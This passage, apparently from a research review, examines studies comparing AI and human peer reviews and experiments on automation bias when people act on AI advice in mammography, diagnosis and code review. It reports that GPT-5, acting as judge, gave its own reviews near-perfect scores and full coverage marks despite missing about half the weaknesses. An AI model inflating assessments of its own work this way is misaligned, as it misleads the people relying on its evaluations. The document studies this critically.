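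GPT-5's reviews were harder to read than human ones by one standard formula, with a reading-ease score of 21.3 against 39.1. The formula is based only on word and sentence length, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of headings and clear organisation. The low score is still some evidence against the idea that people trust AI reviews because the sentences are simple. Readers may be responding to a professional tone instead, as Armstrong's professors may have done.

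Generic comments are easier to recognise. Llama often asked for more analysis of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), more comparisons with recent work or tests on real-world data, requests that suit almost any machine-learning paper. GPT-5, the stronger model, rarely made such requests. A reader who has learned to distrust generic advice will therefore catch the weakest AI reviews, but not a specific criticism that is false.

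### When an AI judge grades the reviews

Fichtl and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate the quality of the ICLR reviews on a 7-point scale. It gave its own reviews an average of 6.7 and the human reviews 3.5. It also gave every one of its own reviews full marks for coverage, although they raised only about half of the weaknesses that human reviewers found. This is partly because the instructions defined coverage as commenting on required topics such as soundness and presentation, which a review could do while missing the main flaw. In the NeurIPS padding experiment, when researchers added useless text to reviews, human evaluators' ratings for coverage rose more than their ratings for any other quality.

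The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5 may also have favoured its own writing, but that can't explain why it gave Qwen's reviews 5.8. Those reviews covered only 26% of the essential concerns raised by human reviewers, and Qwen's scores for the papers were almost uncorrelated with human scores.

An AI judge can be too generous even when its individual ratings agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came close to this level of agreement, matching experts on correctness for 87.9% of items and on significance for 56.7%. Yet the paper's automated benchmark rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, compared with 60.0% in the scientists' ratings. These figures are not directly comparable because the benchmark used new reviews from a later version of the same software, though the researchers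 describe the update as minor. They also list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among the AI judge's failings.

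## Blind comparisons of AI and human reviews

King and Worthington's blind comparison from October 2026 is the best evidence so far that AI feedback deserves its readers' confidence. Based on research on earlier models, they had expected AI to win in some areas some of the time, but it won in all of them.

### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science created to advise academics on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who earn a good fee and may get more paid work if they do well. The reviewers read the whole paper without knowing who wrote it and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received high or very high.

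King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which gave them 124 papers and 134 human reviews, because ten papers had two. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition it had the anonymised paper, the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition it had a prompt written for the purpose and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and kept the judging criteria out of it.

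The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. GPT-5.5 first selected which of seven areas applied to a paper: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then compared the two reviews overall and in each applicable area. Each pair was presented in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. This matters because order alone can change a model's preference, as it did in the TASTE test.

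The AI review won all 132 pairs that had a consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two pairs, GPT-5.5 picked a different winner when the order changed. One chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a small discrepancy the paper does not explain.

Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model. They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30 (87%). If they had no preference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in 100,000. With only thirty judgments from three people, a true rate anywhere between about 69% and 96% would fit the data. Padded reviews won only 64% of the time at NeurIPS, so a preference for longer reviews could explain some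 of the editors' choices but probably not most of them.

King and Worthington also checked the claims in the human reviews and the matched AI reviews against the manuscripts. By EconoTimes' count, AI claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for human claims (15.9%). The AI reviews cited no invented sources.

### Do AI judges just like AI reviews?

GPT-5.5 might have preferred Claude's reviews because they sounded like its own writing. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage, and also kept it among reviews of similar length, so neither wording nor length explains the result.

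Rewriting changes how a review makes its points but not which points it makes, so the rewriting test does not answer the objection that an AI judge may also prefer certain points. In the expert audit of *Nature*-family papers, AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. GPT-5.5 would probably have raised some of Claude's points itself, and may have rated them highly for that reason. Li objects to using an AI judge on these grounds, citing work by Baumann and colleagues on how alike AI models think.

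A shared taste would also help explain the perfect score. A win rate shows how consistently one side wins, but not by how much. If every AI review had a feature that GPT-5.5 slightly preferred, AI could win every pair even if the human reviews were nearly as useful. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, considers a success rate of almost 100% suspicious in itself, because social scientists rarely see one. The editors' 87% is a better guide to the size of the advantage.

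Erz also objects that a language model generated the areas on which the AI judge compared the reviews, and that nobody checked them against a human-written list. But the AI reviews won overall as well as in each area. A different list would change the result only if it included something human reviewers do better, such as knowing which questions in a field are already settled.

The check on claims addresses a different worry, which King and Worthington attribute to Fichtl and colleagues, that overall scores can be too high for reviews that are fluent but generic or poorly grounded in the paper. Taste matters less here because a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that nobody could verify stayed in the total without counting as errors, so a vague reviewer could get a low error rate by writing little that anyone could check. Vagueness is unlikely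 to explain the gap between the AI and human error rates, though. Even if every human claim was checkable, about two-thirds of the AI's claims would have to be uncheckable before its error rate on the rest matched the human one.

Checking criticisms against the manuscript won't catch every bad one, however. GPT-5.2's demand that particle physicists publish material that CERN keeps internal would probably pass, since the material was missing.

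The expert audit relied on specialists' judgment instead, which may partly explain why the two results differ. In the audit, the top-rated human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any AI reviewer, while at rapidPeer the humans' error rate was almost three times the AI's. Opus 4.8 is also newer than any model in the audit, and the rapidPeer figure covers all the human reviewers, not just the best one for each paper.

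A review that makes few wrong claims can still be incomplete. Opus 4.8, for example, missed almost half of the errors that Litvak planted.

### Who is competent to judge a review?

Li's other main objection is that editors who have not studied a paper can't judge the depth of a review. The three editors had not read the manuscripts, and Erz reports that other critics suspect the editors were not specialists in the papers' subjects either.

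King and Worthington repeated the AI judge's comparison, this time giving it the full manuscript. GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and never preferred the human review in both orders. This answers the objection about depth, but only for the AI judge, whose preferences are in doubt. The editors did not have a language model's preferences, but they could not check the reviews, and no human judge in the study was familiar with the paper.

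The papers' authors would have met both conditions, though the NeurIPS data showed that authors tend to prefer favourable reviews. Li accepts that authors may choose the review that requires less work, but thinks a long review that misses the core scientific issues is far worse than a demanding one.

Specialists who read the paper in order to compare its reviews have no stake in the verdict. They are expensive, though, and those in the expert audit often disagreed about which criticisms were significant. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for about half of the papers, which is much closer to a draw than to the rapidPeer result. But the best human review is a very demanding standard, since the scientists picked it after reading all of them. GPT-5.2 would presumably have done better against a typical human reviewer.

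The editors' choices still show something about how editors respond to reviews in their everyday work. The reviews they tended to prefer came from the source with the lower rate of factual errors, so even if they were responding only to polish, trusting the more impressive review would usually have been reasonable in this sample. Their choices don't show how much they would have overestimated what those reviews covered, because they only had to choose between two reviews.

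### What the Harvard study did not measure

King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after revision, or what would happen to research as a whole if journals switched to AI reviews. Evaluators can prefer a review that leads the paper's author to fix the wrong things. Even if each review is good, the collective effects could be bad. If thousands of authors receive the same kinds of advice, their papers may become more alike, and nobody comparing two reviews of one paper would notice.

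The study also leaves open whether AI can help decide what to publish. RapidPeer instructs its reviewers to help the author, not to judge whether the paper suits a journal. Turner, who had earlier argued for giving AI a limited role in checking quality, now thinks that may have been too cautious for the part of reviewing that improves papers. Turner still wants an accountable person to decide which papers are important enough to publish. Turner mentions the psychologist and journal editor Paul Bloom, who ran a paper through Claude after submitting it to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had used it before submitting. This is a favourable opinion from an experienced editor, but it doesn't show whether the extra studies would have been worth doing.

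In ordinary peer review, authors must answer every comment. Li once saw an AI generate more than 30 bullet points on a paper Li was reviewing, and imagined the authors' despair at having to answer them all. A rapidPeer author can ignore trivial comments without penalty, and a judge comparing two reviews has even less reason to mind a long list. According to Li, no study has yet tested how AI reviews affect standard review cycles in a realistic setting.

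Some features of the design may have helped one side or the other. The submissions go back to 2019, so Claude could have learned from the published versions of some of them, including changes that the human reviewers had asked for. King and Worthington acknowledge this and test for it. The human reviewers could consult supplementary files that Claude did not have. Some of the papers were purely qualitative, but Erz notes that almost all were quantitative, and King and Worthington want more evidence before extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclose a conflict of interest because they helped to create and run rapidPeer, although the service's own reviewers lost the comparison, which does little to promote it.

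### An AI advantage in cardiology

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) also found that editors preferred AI reviews. They took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected, with 77 human reviews. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini produced 41 more, in a mode that searches the web at length. Two investigators then put all 118 reviews into a single template, removing bullet points, standard headings and phrases typical of AI. This complements the Harvard test, in which the human reviews were put into the AI's style.

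Two editors, who did not know where the reviews came from, scored each one from 0 to 2 on seven criteria.

| Criterion | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the manuscript | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| Focus | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Balance | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Suggestions | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| Precision | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Politeness | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| Clear recommendation | 1.93 | 1.78 |

Zancanaro and colleagues count five of these differences as significant. They exclude politeness and understanding, although understanding also passes their threshold. The AI scores are so close to the maximum of 2 that the scale could hardly separate a good review from an excellent one. None of the criteria directly measures whether the reviewer found the paper's most serious flaw.

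The study's main test, though, was whether each review's recommendation matched the journal's eventual decision. The AI reviews matched it for 27 of 40 papers (67.5%). The human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of the 32 papers that had one (71.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The human reviewers had an advantage, because the editors had read their reports before deciding. The AI may have had one too, because all 40 papers have since been published and a web search could have found the published versions. Its modest score suggests that this did not help it much.

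Editors rated the AI reviews clearly higher than the human ones, but the AI reviews were no better at predicting the decision. Zancanaro and colleagues therefore claim only that AI is no worse than human reviewers on this measure, and recommend it as a supplement. Giving the AI's verdict extra weight because its review was more precise and balanced would not have helped an editor.

### Three studies that favour human reviewers

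Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (*Postgraduate Medical Journal*, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion after comparing human reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, with reviews by ChatGPT. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

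*Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger human advantage in ophthalmology. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 reviewed 300 manuscripts submitted to three journals in 2023 and 2024. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, and each model recommended rejecting 2%. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), human comments on manuscripts the editor rejected averaged −1.05, compared with −0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for Gemini. Both models' comments were about as positive for rejected papers as for accepted ones, so an author could learn almost nothing from their tone. Several human reviewers criticised one case report for ignoring the usual format, while an AI reviewer praised its formatting.

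Two observers also rated the quality of the comments on 200 of the manuscripts. Humans scored 2.81 out of 3 for critical analysis, compared with 1.71 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Gemini. Humans also scored higher on detail, 2.35 to 1.00, but that scale gave its top two scores only to reviews with line numbers. Moshirfar and colleagues did not ask for line numbers in their two-sentence prompt, which partly explains the models' low score. The models also kept raising the same few topics, which the prompt does less to explain. GPT-4o mentioned novelty for 75% of manuscripts and sample size for 60%.

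*How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) reports a survey of authors who had received human reviews from Review Commons, a service that reviews life sciences papers before they go to a journal. They then received an AI review from qed, a commercial tool that breaks a paper into its claims and looks for gaps in the support for each one. The 109 authors who rated both kinds of review scored the human ones higher on scientific understanding and insight. AI and human reviews scored about the same only on clarity and politeness.

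These authors knew their papers, but they also knew which review came from a machine. The survey compared one AI review with the combined reports of usually three people, who together should cover more than any one of them would. The authors had also already received the human reports, so an AI comment that repeated a point from those reports may have seemed to add little. Two of the survey's three authors founded qed, which makes a result in favour of human reviewers more believable, although the third manages Review Commons.

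Lemberger and colleagues found the strongest support for letting authors check their own drafts with AI before submission, and little support for journals that relied mainly on AI reviews. Opinions varied, though, and one author thought the AI was much more to the point than the human reviewers.

### Model, judge or field?

Academic field explains little of this split. In the three studies of medical journals, AI did better in cardiology, but humans did better in ophthalmology and at *BMJ Open*. Laboratory research may still be harder for AI to review than social science, because much of the relevant knowledge is never written down, but these studies can't test that.

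The type of judge looks like a more promising explanation, but it does not fit all the results. It fits the findings that authors preferred human reviews while editors and an AI judge preferred AI ones. But observers in the ophthalmology study, who had not written the papers, also gave human reviewers higher scores. And in a survey at the AAAI-26 conference that Li cites, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than the human ones. Li's conclusion that the answer is generally "no" when authors or reviewers do the judging is therefore too strong.

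The age of the model fits the results better. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, and qed's training data ended in October of that year. Opus 4.8 is much newer, and the web-searching mode in the cardiology study did not exist when GPT-4o came out. Weak human reviewers can't explain the pattern, because the AI won most decisively against the reviewers with the best pay and instructions.

The newer studies also put more effort into getting good reviews from their models, so the effects of model and method are hard to separate. Moshirfar and colleagues used a two-sentence prompt, while King and Worthington supplied detailed guidelines and used the highest reasoning setting. This may be why Li, who had seen only AI reviews that were clearly worse than the average human one, was surprised to hear that AI reviews beat it. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot to save time is unlikely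 to prompt it as carefully as King and Worthington did, and the author who receives the review cannot tell how much care the reviewer took.

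## Experiments in which people work from AI advice

The editors in King and Worthington's study chose between reviews but never had to act on one. In experiments on reliance, researchers give people a task with a known answer, supply advice that is sometimes wrong or incomplete, and record what they decide. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where the advice is usually a diagnosis. Two studies used code review, which is closer to feedback.

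### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

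| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

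Nobody read the images without a suggestion, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. A reader with their success rates would get about 62% of the 40 test images right (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). Someone who would have scored 55% alone would therefore have gained from the suggestions, even though 30% of them were wrong.

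*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline for accuracy without AI advice. Correct advice made a right decision about ten times as likely (presumably meaning ten times the odds), while wrong advice lowered accuracy well below the baseline.

People may respond similarly to human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. An editor might therefore follow a mistaken human referee as readily as a mistaken AI.

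### Physicians trained to question AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan. These physicians should have been harder to mislead because they had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. The researchers offered half of the physicians the original recommendations and the other half versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

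Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), answers earned credit for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. A participating physician who accepted one wrong diagnosis could therefore lose marks in several places.

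The physicians' average overall score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. For their first-choice diagnosis, the average scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors didn't lower scores in the other three, the adjusted loss in overall score was about 28 points in the cases with errors.

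Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group did. The rest could not be misled by its advice, so the loss among those who consulted it was probably larger than the overall loss.

Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. They might have done even worse without it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice with errors in half the cases was worse than no advice.

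### Do explanations help?

AI feedback usually comes with reasons, which might help a reader spot a mistake. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including any errors, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

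| Format | Average words | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 209 | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group clearly beat the control group. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct.

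Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses at the top of a list at least twice as often as wrong diagnoses with a step-by-step explanation. The two formats were about equally long, so length alone can't explain these results. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options creates an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. They draw on older research into how people judge whether diagrams of possible faults are complete. A numbered list of five weaknesses in a manuscript might have the same effect on an author.

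They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians judge whether the diagnosis was right. The evidence for this is mixed. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with almost no reasoning rejected wrong ones about as often as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. When the step-by-step explanation was faulty but the diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when both were right. They may have recognised the right diagnosis on their own, but the results give little sign that they weighed the explanation.

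Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. When the researchers kept only cases in which the three formats were all right or all wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the list group 95.8%. Another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Each format gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so a few unusual cases could have affected the results.

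The radiologists found the three kinds of output about equally helpful even though their accuracy differed, so a survey of the radiologists would not have revealed the difference.

Reasoning did not help in every study. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

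### When the AI misses something

Following a wrong diagnosis is an error of commission. Readers of feedback find errors of omission harder to notice.

Sánchez describes a small experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Eye-tracking showed that the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so the result doesn't show how often AI prompts mislead readers in ordinary screening.

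Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a similar test with written criticism. They recruited 29 developers, 28 of whom were working professionally at the time, to review short programs in Java or Python. The researchers had planted 48 problems in them, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and errors of logic. For example, one function that should have converted numbers to base 16 used base 8.

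The developers worked in three conditions:

- They reviewed the program from scratch.
- They started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which they could edit, cut or add to.
- They started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated.

The study compared 24 reviews from each condition. The table gives averages per review, except that the share of planted problems is a median and the number of lines is a total.

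| | From scratch | From ChatGPT's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines of code discussed | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its points on average and submitted about 50% more problems than those who started from scratch, but they did not find more of the planted problems. Two outside developers rated the planted problems more severe (2.2 out of 3) than the extra ones found by people alone (1.8) or by ChatGPT (1.6). In one minor point, ChatGPT praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to explain it, although the code was easy to follow. It missed the base-8 error. The developer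 who submitted the code would therefore get a longer review that listed no more of the serious problems.

### Anchoring on the AI's critique

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased the developers' search. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added very few. People working from scratch found half of the planted problems. If the developers with an AI review had found half of the problems it missed, they would have reached 71% (42 + 0.5 × 58).

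Another explanation is that the planted problems ChatGPT missed were also the ones people found hardest. If ChatGPT found only problems that the developers would have found anyway, its review could not have raised their score, whether or not they anchored on it. But the lines of code they discussed suggest that they did anchor. Developers working from scratch looked in different places from one another, while those who started from an AI review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned. In one Java program, three developers working from scratch raised eight problems in places that neither of the other two discussed, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such problems. Two reviewers who start from the same AI critique are therefore more likely to miss the same things.

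Starting from an AI review did not save developers time. Their reviews took longer on average, though the difference could be due to chance. They had to read and check each AI comment, which may have taken up effort they would otherwise have spent searching the code. If so, they searched less because they were busy with the AI's comments, not because they were lazy.

An AI review did not make developers significantly more confident, which counts against the idea that AI feedback always inflates confidence. However, confidence was almost the same whether the final review contained half of the planted problems or usually all of them, so developers apparently could not tell how complete their reviews were, with or without AI. Developers rated their confidence in the review they had submitted, so the ratings do not show how safe they thought the code was.

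The study was small. Given its results, starting from ChatGPT's review could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds of finding a given planted problem. The programs were also short (75 to 528 lines), and the participants had not had time to learn where ChatGPT's reviews were weak.

One of ChatGPT's reviews reported no problems in a Python stopwatch program that contained four. This was almost a natural test of how developers respond to a false all-clear, but the study had only about two reviews per program in each condition, too few to show their response.

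A starting review can also draw attention to problems a person would otherwise overlook. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some after seeing earlier comments. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bug. An incomplete critique may therefore help people find more problems of the same type but make them worse at finding others.

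Anchoring seems to depend on when people see the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgment. The researchers had not expected to see the effect so clearly in experienced clinicians. But Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed their first ideas, and barely helped if they came later. Showing advice early may therefore increase both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

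### CriticGPT and human–AI teams

An older OpenAI study had a more favourable result. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They wanted to help the people who rate a model's answers for RLHF, since these raters can miss errors.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bugs themselves, they could see whether a critique had missed one. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model and then the critic.

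CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Their critiques were shorter than the models', and some of them did not know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models, but describe these contractors as typical of those who worked on ChatGPT.

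The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust this balance when CriticGPT wrote a critique. They generated 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more false or trivial claims. A long critique from such a system could therefore be more complete but less reliable.

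To test teams of humans and AI, the researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, the teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. The teams' critiques included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those written by people alone. Contractors often deleted the model's comments or kept them unchanged, and added their own less often.

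The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study also did more to filter the AI's review than to extend it. This may explain why they did not benefit from the AI's help, while people using CriticGPT did. CriticGPT was better at finding bugs than its users, so they could improve their critiques just by keeping its correct comments. In Tufano and colleagues' study, GPT-4's reviews contained slightly fewer of the planted problems than people found without them, so keeping its comments brought no gain.

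Current models find many more errors than GPT-4 did. A person who edits a current model's review may therefore produce a better review than they could alone, even if they add nothing. But anyone who counts the result as both a human review and an AI review has only one set of criticisms, with some of the mistakes removed.

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to look for missed problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The comparison is slightly biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a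 problem, and a convincing but false criticism could have persuaded some raters. Still, the result suggests that human approval can also create false confidence and that an AI critic can help correct it.

### Evidence that advice helps

AI advice has improved results in large medical trials. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists screened mammograms with or without AI support. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their workload was 44% lower with AI. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the radiologists would have missed. This number might have risen if AI support had made radiologists careless about cancers it did not flag, but it was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

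Open-ended diagnosis has produced weaker results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to the model must often have failed to get its best answer or to use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial that found a modest improvement in patient care tasks.

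Relying too little on AI can therefore be as harmful as relying too much. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, yet the radiologists rejected 6% to 25% of its correct diagnoses, depending on the format and the explanation. An author who dismisses AI feedback as fluent nonsense can likewise reject correct criticism.

Sánchez suggests that advice may work better when people can check it easily. When a mammography system marks a region, the radiologist can look at it again. Checking a diagnosis written in confident prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Criticisms of a manuscript also vary in how easy they are to check. An author can check in seconds whether two numbers disagree, but may need days to decide whether a method suits the question.

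### A trial in real consultations

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias in everyday work at two hospitals in western China. The trial included 2,069 patients or their carers and 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and the specialist spent about 15 seconds on average reading it. For the other patients, the specialist saw only their age and sex.

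The consultations were 29% shorter when patients used the chatbot without help from staff, and patients found communication easier. To see whether the reports had changed the specialists' decisions, the researchers tested whether a statistical classifier could tell which notes came from patients who had used the chatbot, and it performed close to chance. They also found no significant difference in the notes on history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues conclude that the specialists did not directly adopt the AI's content.

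The conclusion is more convincing for copying than for automation bias in general. The specialists read the reports on the patients' phones, which the researchers arranged to prevent copying into the notes. Between about a quarter and a third of the notes also had nothing to compare with the reports for the history, diagnosis or tests. The comparison could not show whether a specialist who wrote nothing down had relied on the report.

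The researchers looked for systematic differences between groups, so they could have missed cases in which a report changed one patient's diagnosis for better or worse. They also did not plant errors. The reports agreed with the specialists' notes in roughly two-thirds of cases and openly disagreed in fewer than 6%. This agreement could mean that the specialists followed the AI, or that both reached the same sensible conclusion.

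Most specialists said the reports were useful. Of the 72 who found them helpful for clinical decisions, 63 valued the suggested diagnoses. They may have used the suggestions to save time without changing their decisions, which would be a good use of advice.

### How realistic are the errors?

Experiments need enough mistakes to measure, so they often make the AI wrong more often than it would be in practice. Sánchez makes this criticism of Dratsch and colleagues' study, in which 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. The overall loss of accuracy, compared with advice that is always right, is

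share of wrong suggestions × drop in accuracy when a suggestion is wrong.

For inexperienced radiologists, this gives 0.30 × 59.9, or about 18 percentage points. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong, the result would have been 1.2 points. An experiment with many wrong suggestions can therefore greatly exaggerate the total harm, even if it correctly measures how people respond to each one.

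People might also handle each error worse when errors are rarer, because they check an aid less after it has worked well for a long time. Radiologists who see 12 wrong suggestions in 40 have plenty of chances to become suspicious. The drop might be larger than 60 points for someone who had seen 500 good suggestions in a row, but the experiments were too short to test this.

Real error rates depend on what counts as an error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven mammography studies and found that the proportion of false negatives ranged from 0.02% to 0.12%, and that of false positives from about 11% to 72%. Both depended on how suspicious an image had to look before the AI flagged it. False negatives were bound to be rare because few women in a screening programme have cancer.

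For AI feedback, the objection applies mainly to wrong comments. Specialists judged about 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms in the *Nature*-family audit to be wrong or unclear, and King and Worthington's checks found errors in 5.5% of assessments of Claude's claims. In Qazi and colleagues' experiment, the AI advice contained errors in half of the cases, far above both figures. The objection is weaker for omissions, because ChatGPT missed 58% of the planted problems in the code-review experiment and the systems in Litvak's test missed between 29% and 70%. The experiments on incomplete advice may therefore be closer to real AI feedback than those on wrong advice.

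### From diagnosis to feedback

A suggested diagnosis answers the question a physician must decide, so following the advice is nearly the same as making the decision. A review contains many separate comments, and an author can accept some and reject others. This should make it easier to limit the damage from a wrong comment, but not from a problem the review missed.

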